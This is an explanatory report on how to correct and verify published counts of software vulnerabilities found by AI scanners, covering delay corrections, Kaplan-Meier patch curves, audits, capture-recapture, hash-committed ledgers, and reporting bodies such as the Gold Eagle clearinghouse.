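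After the early surge, reports declined at most of the HackerOne programmes that Grossklags and his colleagues tested. They took this as a sign that the websites had become safer, but the people searching for flaws may also have moved on once they had found the easy ones. On Wooyun, a Chinese platform where anyone could report a flaw in any website, reports mostly increased. Grossklags and his colleagues suggested that these companies were poorly prepared to deal with them, though a growing number of people searching would have produced the same trend.

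Reporting biases can also run in opposite directions, because victims of attacks usually want a low count, while a company selling a tool that finds flaws benefits from a high one. If a regulator receives 100 breach reports and believes that companies report 40% of breaches, it can reasonably estimate a total of 250. A similar upward correction to the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported to curl would make the count less accurate, because curl's maintainers judged only five of them to be vulnerabilities.

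## Statistical corrections and the data they need

If a regulator estimates that 40% of breaches are reported, it can turn 100 reports into an estimate of 250 breaches. Most corrections for vulnerability counts work the same way. The arithmetic is simple, but each correction depends on an assumption about the missing cases, and most need records that companies keep but do not publish.

### Events that are not yet in the data

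Reporting delay makes recent months look quieter than they were. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, proposed this correction for US cyber incidents:

corrected count = reported count ÷ F(a)

Here a is the time since the incidents happened, and F(a) is the share of incidents that become known within that time. If 60% become known within a year, 120 reported incidents from a year ago imply that about 200 occurred.

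F, the share of incidents that become known within a given time, is hard to estimate because past reports over-represent short delays. A recent incident can appear in the data only if someone reported it quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every incident becomes known within two years. Of the incidents from two years ago, 60 became known in the first year and 40 in the second. Of those from one year ago, 120 are known so far. Pooling the two groups gives 180 of 220 incidents, or 82%, known within a year, which would correct the 120 to only 147. Sangari and Dallal avoid this error by estimating how common each delay is only from incidents old enough to have shown it. Only the older group could show a delay of more than a year, and 40 of its 100 incidents did, so the share known within a year is 60%.

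In Sangari and Dallal's data, which combined several private collections, raw incident counts seemed to fall after 2016, while the corrected counts rose. The delays fell into two clusters. They attributed the shorter delays to incidents that organisations noticed almost at once, which made up between 8% and 18% of the total. The average delay in that cluster rose from under 60 days in early 2016 to about 140 days in early 2018, so they had to re-estimate the pattern of delays for each two-year period.

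Even then, the method made errors in both directions. It used the counts available at the end of 2017 to predict the counts a year later, and its predictions for recent months were too low. In the same test a year later, its predictions were mostly too high.

Vulnerability data have the same problem, because disclosure deadlines change. Anthropic's shorter deadlines apply to reports sent from January 2027 onward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50% of a month's findings were public after four months under the old policy, and that 80% will be under the new one. If a month had 100 findings, 80 would be public after four months, and a correction based on the old pattern would double that to an estimate of 160.

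CVE records show how uneven the delays can be. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, 2020) reports a median of 51 days between assigning a CVE number and publishing the record, but a mean of 162 days and a maximum of about 17 years. A correction based on a single average delay would therefore be inaccurate for most months' figures.

To let others make this correction, a company would have to release the dates on which it discovered, reported and published each finding. The dates also need to be real rather than placeholders. Sangari and Dallal found large spikes on 1 January, apparently because someone had entered that date whenever only the year was known. F covers only events that eventually become known, so the correction cannot account for flaws that a company fixes and never discloses.

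### Bugs that are still open

In May 2026, Anthropic said that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs it had reported to them. It also said that such bugs take two weeks to patch on average, but didn't say whether that average covers only the 75 patched bugs. If it does, it leaves out 455 open bugs, including the slowest ones.

Counting only patched bugs can greatly understate the average time to patch. In an invented example, ten bugs are reported on the same day, and maintainers patch four of them after 5, 10, 15 and 26 days, an average of 14 days. If the other six are still open after 60 days, the average for all ten will be at least 41.6 days, and that minimum rises each day they stay open.

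The published totals allow a rough estimate for Anthropic's bugs. Garrity reckoned that Anthropic had taken about 60 days to send its reports. If it sent the 530 at a steady pace, the open bugs had been waiting about 30 days on average. Together with two weeks for each patched bug, that makes

455 × 30 + 75 × 14 = 14,700 days of waiting

for 75 patches, or one patch for every 196 days. If a bug's chance of getting a patch stays the same from day to day, 196 days is also the expected time to patch. Anthropic thought it was missing some patches, but even if it had missed as many as it counted, the same calculation would give about 90 days.

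A Kaplan-Meier curve is a better method because it does not require a constant chance. It shows the share of bugs still open at each age:

share still open = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) × …

For each period after a bug is reported, n is the number of bugs still open and under observation at the start, and d is the number patched during the period. A bug that is still open when its observation ends counts in n only until then, so there is no need to guess its patch date.

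In a hypothetical example, a company reports 100 bugs on the first day of each month from April to June, and the data end on 30 June. Maintainers patch 20 bugs from each batch in the first month after reporting. The remaining June bugs then drop out because the data end. Of the 160 unpatched bugs from April and May, maintainers patch 24 in the second month after reporting, including ten from April. Only the 70 remaining April bugs have a third month of data, and maintainers patch seven of them in that month.

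| Month after the report | Open bugs under observation | Patched | Share patched that month | Share of all bugs still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 60 | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 160 | 24 | 15% | 68% |
| Third | 70 | 7 | 10% | 61% |

The curve implies that 39% of bugs are patched within three months, whereas dividing all 91 patches by all 300 bugs gives 30%. The 91 patched bugs were patched in about four weeks on average. The median time to patch for all bugs must be more than three months, because over half are still open at that point.

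Combining the three batches assumes that maintainers will patch the June bugs as quickly as they patched the April ones. Plotting a separate curve for each reporting month would test this assumption and show whether maintainers slow down as reports pile up. A bug that a maintainer refuses to fix should stay in the data as open, because removing it would make the curve look better.

Curves are also more informative when patch times vary widely. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Flaws in Chromium's stable releases took 81 days to patch on average, but a fifth of all the vulnerabilities in the study were patched within five days.

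An outsider could already draw a rough curve for Anthropic's findings. The Anthropic ledger shows the status and discovery date of each reported finding, and its data file includes patch dates for findings whose details are public. But the curve would measure time from discovery instead of from the report, and roughly 400 bugs that Anthropic knows are patched would appear open. Adding a report date and a patch date to every entry would solve both problems.

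### Candidates that nobody has reviewed

By May, reviewers had upheld 1,094 of the 1,752 severe ratings they checked, or 62.4%. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 candidates its model had rated severe and projected nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities. The projection assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones. They may differ if, for instance, reviewers began with the candidates that were easiest to reproduce.

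Without that assumption, the data set only these limits:

lowest possible number = 1,094

highest possible number = 1,094 + 4,450 = 5,544

The lower limit applies if none of the unreviewed candidates is severe, and the upper limit if all of them are. A weaker assumption than Anthropic's can still narrow the range. If the unreviewed candidates are at least half as likely to be severe as the reviewed ones, but no more likely, the total is between about 2,480 and 3,870. Anthropic's projection is at the top of this range.

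A random audit would do much better. Suppose that Anthropic drew 400 of the 4,450 unreviewed candidates at random and sent them all for review. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 400)

where p is the share that reviewers confirm as severe. The margin is largest when p is 50%, at about five percentage points. If reviewers confirmed 200 of the 400 (an invented result), the estimate for the unreviewed group would be 2,225, give or take about 220. Adding the 1,094 already confirmed gives a total of roughly 3,100 to 3,540, a range about a tenth as wide as the one without assumptions.

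Such an audit would be manageable. Outside firms reviewed 4,476 candidates for Anthropic between 22 May and 2 November, about 27 a day, so 400 reviews would take them around two weeks. The margin of error depends almost entirely on sample size, so a second sample of 400, drawn from the 31,590 candidates unreviewed in November, would give an estimate that is about as precise.

The audit works only if reviewers see a random sample of candidates and reach a verdict on each one. If they could not decide on 40 of the 400, the range would widen by ten percentage points, because anywhere from none to all of the 40 might be severe. Reviewers' mistakes also affect an audit's result, which applies only to the group from which the sample came. This audit would miss severe flaws among the 16,817 candidates that the model rated lower.

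Where a company has already reviewed some groups more heavily than others, weighting can correct the balance. Each reviewed case counts as 1 divided by its chance of review:

estimated real flaws = sum of (1 ÷ chance of review) over all confirmed findings

In an invented example, a company has 200 candidates that look serious and 800 that do not. It reviews a random 80% of the first group and a random 10% of the second.

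| Group | Candidates | Reviewed | Confirmed | Weight | Estimated real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks serious | 200 | 160 | 144 | 1.25 | 180 |
| Other | 800 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 184 | | 580 |

The company could report a true positive rate of 77% (184 out of 240), but only about 58% of its candidates are real.

Anthropic's May figures allow the same calculation. Reviewers had assessed 28% of the candidates that the model rated severe and about 0.9% of the others, so each review represents roughly 3.5 candidates in the first group and 114 in the second. Weighting the reviews this way would raise the true positive rate from 90.8% to about 93%, but this estimate is valid only if reviewers chose candidates at random within each group. It also depends heavily on the roughly 148 reviews of lower-rated candidates.

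Others can use weighting only if a company publishes the rule that decides which candidates go to review, the number of candidates in each group, and the verdicts. The method fails for any group with no chance of review, because that group has no verdicts to weight.

### Flaws that one search missed

Audits and weighting deal with candidates that a tool has already produced. Capture-recapture estimates how many flaws the tool missed, using the overlap between two separate searches. If the first search finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws appear in both, the estimate is

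total flaws = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one team finds 200 flaws and another finds 150, with 30 in common. The second team found 30 of the first team's 200, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all flaws, there are 1,000 in total (150 / 0.15). The two teams have found 320 different flaws, so about 680 remain undiscovered.

Leverett and colleagues describe a way to estimate what share of flaws testers find. A security team leaves known flaws unfixed and checks whether the testers find them again. Another version uses flaws planted in the code. If testers find 20 of 50 planted flaws, they have probably found about 40% of the real ones, provided the planted flaws are no easier to find.

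Capture-recapture assumes that the code does not change between searches, that analysts can tell when two reports describe the same flaw, that the searches are independent, and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The last two assumptions are the least realistic.

Easy flaws make the estimate too low even when the searches are independent. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and two teams each find 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, or 170 flaws per team. By chance, both teams will find about 64 of the same easy flaws and nine of the same hard ones. The formula gives 170 × 170 ÷ 73, or about 396, when the true number is 1,000. The easy flaws produce most of the overlap, which makes both searches look more thorough than they were.

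Similar tools lower the estimate further, because they tend to miss the same flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 265 code changes from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL, each of which had introduced a vulnerability that was discovered later. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, and all eight missed the same 23. If their errors had been independent at those rates, the chance of all eight missing a given vulnerability would have been about 1 in 5,000, and there would probably have been no vulnerability that all eight missed.

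Because the true total is known here, the results can also test capture-recapture. OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 202 of the flaws and its predecessor GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. The formula gives 202 × 148 ÷ 144, or about 208. Together the two models found 206 different flaws, so a company using this method would conclude that about two remained, when there were 59.

The choice of the second search can change the answer several-fold. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) ran AI agents on 20 open-source projects as they stood in January 2025 and compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. These included bugs of all kinds, many with no effect on security. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reported an average of 2,774 findings per run, and 57% of one run's findings also appeared in another.

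Treating two of these runs as separate searches gives an estimated total of 2,774 ÷ 0.57, or about 4,900. But an average run found only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, so using the maintainers as the second search gives 2,774 ÷ 0.076, or about 36,500. False alarms affect both estimates, and neither calculation removes them.

The higher estimate may be too high. The agents reported more errors in arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kinds of input, so their findings probably overlapped less than those of two searches for the same kinds of bug would. Still, a panel of AI judges confirmed as real 84% of the agents' findings that matched no maintainer's fix. The panel agreed with a human grader on 93% of the findings that both could decide.

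Repeated runs of one tool can mislead in a similar way. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) had models search the same code five times and compared their findings with those of Snyk Code, a security company's scanner. Of the scanner's findings that a model detected at all, 85% turned up in all five runs. Of the models' other findings, only 14% turned up in all five, and half appeared just once. The stable findings alone would suggest that the search was almost complete.

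Using different models helps, but only partly. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten cheaper models could find real vulnerabilities that AI had discovered earlier. They could find most of them, though not in any single run. Spreading the same number of runs across several models worked better than repeating one, because the models missed only some of the same vulnerabilities. A company that wants a credible estimate should therefore pair its AI search with a method as different as possible, such as human experts or fuzzing, and publish how many vulnerabilities each found and how many both found.

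### How often people find the same flaw

Rediscovery studies measure this overlap in practice. They began in a debate about whether governments should keep vulnerabilities secret for their own use, which is riskier if others are likely to find the same ones. Two studies from 2017 reached different answers. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, many of them in browsers and Android. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret, along with working attacks that used them. Atefi and colleagues later examined more than 31,000 reports about Chromium and Firefox.

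| Study | Flaws | Share that others found |
|---|---|---|
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | Publicly reported flaws, several products | 15% to 20% within a year |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret flaws with working attacks | About 5.7% within a year |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable releases | 8.6% before or after the patch |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, stable releases | 9.3% before or after the patch |

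Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of flaw. People keep a flaw secret for years because it is valuable and hard to find. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only when someone made the flaw public. The browser figures are low partly because maintainers usually fix a reported flaw within weeks, after which few people can find it again. Duplicate reports also usually earn no reward, so some finders may not send them.

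Atefi and colleagues also found that rediscoveries cluster in the first days after a report and then become rare. They inferred that a limited number of flaws are quick to find, while others can stay hidden for a long time. This pattern makes capture-recapture estimates too low.

AI seems to have made collisions much more common. Under the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* rules, anyone who identifies a bug with AI help must treat it as public, on the grounds that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the project kept this principle when it tidied up the rules in late November. Reporters now post the fix publicly and send the code that triggers the bug to the maintainers privately.

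Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained in May that people running the same tools on the same code kept reporting the same bugs. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that submissions to the kernel's security list rose over two years from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Other maintainers had similar experiences. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) describes a maintainer of another project who was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered through research with a language model.

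None of these maintainers published a rate, and their accounts may overstate how common duplicates are in general, because duplicates are annoying and easy to remember and the Linux kernel is searched far more than most software. Anthropic's ledger provides a little data. In September, 18 of its fixed entries, or 9%, were flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity described one such case in OpenSSL, where the security company AISLE had found a flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report. The 9% excludes cases where the other finder was slower or did not report the flaw.

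If different AI tools find the same flaws, a backlog of unpatched flaws is more dangerous than the older studies suggest, because attackers can run similar tools.

Duplicate reports have another use. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used them to measure how quickly New Yorkers report fallen trees and similar problems. A count of reports cannot separate a district with few problems from one whose residents rarely report them. But once the first report shows that a problem exists, the number of further reports before the city responds shows how readily people report it:

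reporting rate = further reports ÷ total time the known problems stayed open

They found that some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others.

A software project could apply this method to vulnerabilities. In a hypothetical example, 50 known flaws stay open for 20 days each, and other people send 40 more reports about them. That is 40 reports over 1,000 days of exposure, or 0.04 a day per flaw, so a flaw waits an average of 25 days before someone reports it. Another project with equally few flaws on record but no duplicate reports may have nobody searching it. The method assumes a steady rate of reporting, which is doubtful when a new AI model sets off many searches at once. It also requires the dates and senders of duplicate reports, which vendors rarely publish.

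### Whether there is a total to estimate

All these estimates of hidden flaws assume that the number of flaws is fixed. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that in practice the supply is unlimited. The security expert Dan Geer has argued that flaws are scarce enough for someone to buy up the whole market. If few remain, it makes sense to pay people to find and remove them. If the supply is unlimited, the money is better spent on distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks.

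Spring starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Being free of vulnerabilities is such a property, so no general method can list all the vulnerabilities in every program. Spring adds that a program connected to a network has effectively unlimited input, and that what counts as a vulnerability changes with an organisation's security policy.

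The theorem shows that no method works for every program, but it does not show that each program contains endless flaws. Spring acknowledges that specialised tools can prove particular properties of particular systems. The number of flaws also depends on what counts as one flaw. Endless inputs may exploit a single missing check, but the CVE rules would normally count that as one flaw because one repair fixes it. A program with finite code can contain only a finite number of separate errors of that kind.

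Even so, some evidence suggests that the total cannot be determined in practice. Paina and colleagues found that the results of repeated AI searches fitted a model with a stable core of common findings and an infinite pool of rare ones, so that more searching always turns up something new. A capture-recapture estimate is then best read as the number of flaws that a given kind of search could find with a given amount of effort. That number is still useful to a defender who expects attackers to search in the same way.

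### Findings per unit of effort

If the number of findings depends on how hard people look, an obvious correction is to divide it by the effort. Suppose a company's reviewers confirm 50 flaws in 100 hours one quarter and 90 flaws in 300 hours the next. The total rises by 80% because the reviewers worked three times as long, but the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 flaws an hour. The rate may have fallen because the software has fewer flaws, or because the company moved on to code that is harder to review.

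Each unit of effort has a weakness. Lines of code are easy to count, but they don't reflect how the search was set up. In Paina and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna produced 65 findings when it searched each project in one session, and 2,774 when the researchers split the same projects into 740 smaller reviews and gave it more guidance. The projects total about 1.1 million lines, so the rate rose from 0.06 to 2.4 findings per thousand lines.

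Computing cost captures more of the effort, but findings per dollar fall as spending rises. Luna made 2,027 findings for $8 at its lowest effort setting and 6,636 for $131 at its highest, which is just over three times the findings for about 16 times the money. A company that searches briefly will therefore look more efficient than one that searches thoroughly with the same model.

Prices also differ between models. Yang and colleagues estimated that Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.44 per code change and GLM 5.3 cost $4.99, although the two found almost the same share of flaws. If prices fall, findings per dollar will rise even if the search does not improve. Comparing two searches at the same budget, or plotting cumulative findings against spending, is therefore safer than relying on findings per dollar alone.

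Anthropic does not publish the amount of code, computing or review time behind its dashboard. It says the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported by November were in 680 projects, or about 7.5 per project, but that count includes only projects in which it had something to report. By May it had already scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the denominator should include any in which it found nothing.

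### What no correction can repair

Using several corrections together multiplies their errors. Suppose an analyst divides a published count by the estimated shares of flaws found, confirmed and published, and gets 1,000 flaws. If each of the three shares could be a fifth higher or lower than estimated, the true number could be anywhere from about 580 to 1,950.

Companies that publish nothing leave the hardest gap to fill. Anthropic's published count of 4,450 unreviewed severe candidates set an upper limit, but there is no such limit for a silent company's flaws. Weighting does not help either, because it assumes that silent companies resemble some that publish, and the disclosure models give reasons to expect that they are worse. Outsiders can search a silent company's public code or watch for attacks on its products, but for its internal systems they usually have to wait for a breach or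 a law that requires it to report.

| Bias | Correction | Data needed | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events are missing | Divide by the share known at that age | Dates of discovery, report and publication | Events that never become public; sudden changes in delay |
| Patch times leave out open bugs | Kaplan-Meier curve by reporting month | Report date, patch date and outcome for each bug | Silent patches; users who do not install them |
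| Nobody has reviewed some candidates | Upper and lower limits, then a random audit | Number unreviewed; verdicts on a random sample | Reviewers' mistakes |
| Reviewers favoured some candidates | Weighting by the chance of review | Selection rule, group sizes and verdicts | Groups with no chance of review |
| A search missed some flaws | Capture-recapture | Matched lists from two very different searches | Flaws that neither kind of search can find |
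| Companies search with unequal effort | Findings per line, dollar or review hour | Code searched, set-up, cost and hours | Differences in how hard the code is to search |
| Some companies publish nothing | None | Outside searches or compulsory reports | An unknown number of flaws with no upper limit |

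## Ways of reporting that outsiders can check

Most of the corrections above depend on records that companies keep to themselves. Some ways of reporting would let outsiders see those records, let a trusted body examine them in private, or at least stop a company from changing them later.

### Committing to a finding in advance

Anthropic cannot safely describe an unpatched flaw, but it can publish a digest of the description and release the description later. It calculates the digest with SHA-3-512, a hash function that turns a file of any length into a 512-bit string. The same file always produces the same digest, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its digest or to make two files with the same digest.

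Anthropic uses the digests in its ledger as follows:

1. It writes up the finding in a file that records the project, the version and location of the faulty code, a technical description, the steps to reproduce the problem and any severity ratings so far.
2. It puts the file in a fixed format, so that a stray space cannot change the result, and computes the digest.
3. It publishes the digest with a date, but keeps the project's name and the type of flaw secret.
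4. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the file.
5. Anyone can then compute the digest of the published file and compare it with the one in the ledger.

If a file's digest matches the one published earlier, the file has not changed since that digest first appeared. This stops a company from improving its findings in hindsight. For instance, the file preserves Claude's original severity rating, so Anthropic can't quietly lower it after a maintainer disagrees.

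A match doesn't show that the flaw is real, because a company can just as easily compute the digest of an invented one. Someone still has to test the flaw once the file is public. A match also doesn't prove that the company had the finding on the date it gives. A digest doesn't record when it was computed, and the company fills in the dates itself, so it could compute a digest today and date it last month. To rule this out, somebody else must have seen the digest at the time, for example by saving a copy of the ledger or by running a time-stamping service that signs each digest on arrival.

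The largest gap is that a company does not have to commit to everything it finds. In November, about four-fifths of Anthropic's candidates had no ledger entry, and outsiders cannot use the ledger to learn about findings that Anthropic left out at the start. They can still see when Anthropic commits to a finding and never reveals it, because the company promises never to remove a digest, and anyone with an old copy of the ledger can check whether it has.

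A company could also cheat by using withdrawn entries, which include the old versions of edited findings. It could commit to two versions of one finding, one rating the flaw critical and the other medium, then later reveal whichever version the maintainer agreed with and withdraw the other. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this. But by November it had marked 2,073 of its entries (28%) as withdrawn or duplicate, and outsiders can see only a digest and a date for those it marked before revealing the finding.

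A company could close most of these gaps by automatically committing to a digest of every candidate as soon as the model produces it, before anyone reviews it. Computing digests for all of Anthropic's nearly 38,000 candidates would take seconds. The list of digests would also make a random audit more trustworthy, because the company could not drop or replace candidates after learning which ones the auditor had selected. The auditor could examine withdrawn entries in confidence. The company could still hide a search by running it outside the logged system.

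### A standard set of figures

Digests protect individual findings, but readers also need totals they can compare. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) proposed 16 figures that every report on an AI vulnerability search should include. "Bugonomics" is their word for the economics of finding, proving and fixing bugs. The table groups the figures by what a reader could learn from them.

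| Figures to report | What readers could learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw candidates, candidates without duplicates, reports submitted, findings accepted, share of reports accepted | How many findings drop out at each stage | Companies may merge duplicates differently |
| Severity, whether an attacker could use the flaw, supporting evidence | How much the findings matter | The evidence must stay secret until users have a patch |
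| Hours spent on validation, on judging impact and on maintainers' review | How much skilled work each accepted finding takes | Volunteers rarely log their time |
| Number of runs, cost of failed runs, time to the first useful finding, effort spent building the search system, total computing cost | How hard the company had to search | Companies may treat these as trade secrets |
| Status of patches and tests | Whether the search led to repairs | Some maintainers patch silently |

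Anthropic's dashboard already gives some of these figures. An important omission is the number of reports that maintainers accepted.

Counting failed runs can multiply the apparent cost of a finding. Anthropic reported that the run in which Mythos Preview found an old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $50. That run was one of about a thousand, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen more findings. Pesoli and colleagues took "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives an average cost per finding of at most $833 for 24 findings or $417 for 48. The $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

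Even the average leaves out most of the human work. In Pesoli and colleagues' model, the full cost is

cost per accepted vulnerability = (search + validation + preparing fixes + maintainers' review) ÷ accepted vulnerabilities

They applied part of it to the 112 reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla about Firefox, of which 22 described vulnerabilities. If checking a report takes between half an hour and two hours, and an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour, checking alone costs $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22. The hours and wages are assumptions, but they show that checking could easily cost as much as searching. If a company published its review hours, outsiders could use those instead of guessing.

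Standard figures prevent a company from choosing the denominator that makes its results look best, but the company can still choose which searches to report. It could run ten searches and fill in all 16 figures for only the best one. Registering each search before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, would reduce this problem. The company could publish a digest of its plan, including the projects and the budget, and later account for every plan on the list. Readers would still have to trust the figures, because nobody outside the company can see how many runs failed.

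Most of the figures take little work to collect because the search system already logs them, but maintainers would have to report their own time. If they filled out a two-minute form for each of the 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard, it would take them about 170 hours in total, and many of them are already overloaded. Asking about a random tenth of the reports would cut this to 17 hours and still give a usable average if most maintainers replied.

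Pesoli and colleagues argue that companies can publish totals for a whole search without revealing how to attack anything. This is mostly right, but totals for small groups of projects are risky. A company that lists nine unpatched critical flaws in one named project tells attackers where to look. Changes in a total can reveal the same thing. If a company reports 50 critical flaws in 20 projects, then adds one project and reports 59, readers can guess that the new project has about nine. Companies can avoid this by adding projects in large batches and giving figures for each project only after users have had time to patch. Reproduction steps and the location of the faulty code need to stay secret for longer.

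### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Several companies may each find and count the same flaw, and outsiders cannot match the findings while the details are secret. A shared custodian that receives every company's reports in confidence can match them.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed the US Treasury to form a clearinghouse that AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily. It would coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, validate findings and help distribute patches. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that it coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make them.

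Gold Eagle's software takes in AI-generated reports, checks them and merges duplicates. Reports that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, an older platform, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). CERT/CC runs VINCE and uses it to contact the companies whose products have the flaw. CERT/CC is housed in a federally funded research centre. National Law Review (2026) explains that such centres must be free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private industry, which makes them better suited than a security vendor to keep companies' secrets.

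Merging duplicates removes double counting among the companies that take part. Gold Eagle could also publish how many flaws two or more contributors had found separately. Capture-recapture needs this overlap, which no single company can measure. But Gold Eagle receives only what people choose to send. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that coordination "only works on the people inside the tent". Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, expected people to turn to Gold Eagle only when a flaw needed national coordination. If he is right, its cases will be more serious than the average AI finding, and outsiders will learn little about the rest from its totals.

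Moussouris said that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. That would further delay the public figures. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the US government and most private organisations still lack basic processes for handling vulnerabilities. A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract hackers. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, which secures AI-written code, saw no need for the government to step in.

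Some of these critics have a stake in the answer, since Chainguard runs the Athena coalition, which does similar work. Lorenc thought concern about validating findings was "probably a bit outdated" because organisations had become much better at recognising false alarms. The curl reports from November only partly support him. Most described real bugs, but few described vulnerabilities, and somebody still had to sort them.

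The White House announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but the government does not seem to have published any totals since. It did not name the participating companies at launch, though Anthropic had said it would take part, according to an earlier Cybersecurity Dive article. Lightwell, an industry clearinghouse from IBM and Red Hat, has published a count of more than 400 previously unknown flaws fixed in Java libraries since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). Readers can't tell from that number alone how many reports Lightwell received or how long the repairs took.

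Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody will know whether Gold Eagle helped. If it reports next year that vendors patch its cases in a median of 40 days, readers will need to know how long similar cases took before July 2026.

### Legal protection for companies that share

A company that tells the government about an unpatched flaw may worry that a regulator or a court will later use the report against it. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US government agency, said there was little detail about what protection companies would get. He thought clearer protection would make them more willing to report.

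The main existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to a law firm's alert on Mondaq, the act shields companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats and defences. It also provides confidentiality and protects them from antitrust claims and regulatory enforcement. The firm advises companies to check whether the act fully covers what they do through Gold Eagle.

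The act was due to end in September 2025, and Congress has extended it only until 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A lapse could reduce the number of reports Gold Eagle receives, even if companies were finding more flaws than ever.

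### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has a much older system for sharing embarrassing information. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and dangerous situations, and NASA removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person who committed it reports it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

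Reporters therefore benefit from being candid, and they send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and cannot punish them. The Treasury, by contrast, includes the office that supervises national banks, so a bank that reports its flaws to Gold Eagle may reasonably want a firm promise about who will see them.

NASA's system makes people less afraid to report, but reporting is still voluntary. Its operators warn that the reports are not a random sample and cannot be used to measure how common a problem is. Reports may rise only because a safety campaign has persuaded more pilots to submit them. The reports are most useful for learning how things go wrong, and a vulnerability clearinghouse could publish similar anonymised accounts even if its totals could not be used to estimate rates.

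### Totals from encrypted data

NASA has to see a report before it can remove the names. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that computes totals without anyone seeing the individual figures. Each company encrypts its data before sending it. The platform adds the numbers while they are still encrypted, and only the companies acting together can decrypt the result.

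In a pilot, six large companies used the platform to calculate what share of them had adopted each of 171 security measures, so that each company could compare itself with its peers. They also used it to link the financial losses from 49 security incidents to the measures that had failed. Companies rarely discuss such losses with competitors, so the pilot produced information that a voluntary public report would probably have left out.

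The same method could give the total number of unpatched critical flaws at ten AI developers, or the share of suspected flaws that their reviewers confirmed. It removes the fear of embarrassment but not the bias from who takes part, since six willing companies with good records would not represent the industry well. Very small groups are also unsafe because, if only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own number from the total to learn the other's.

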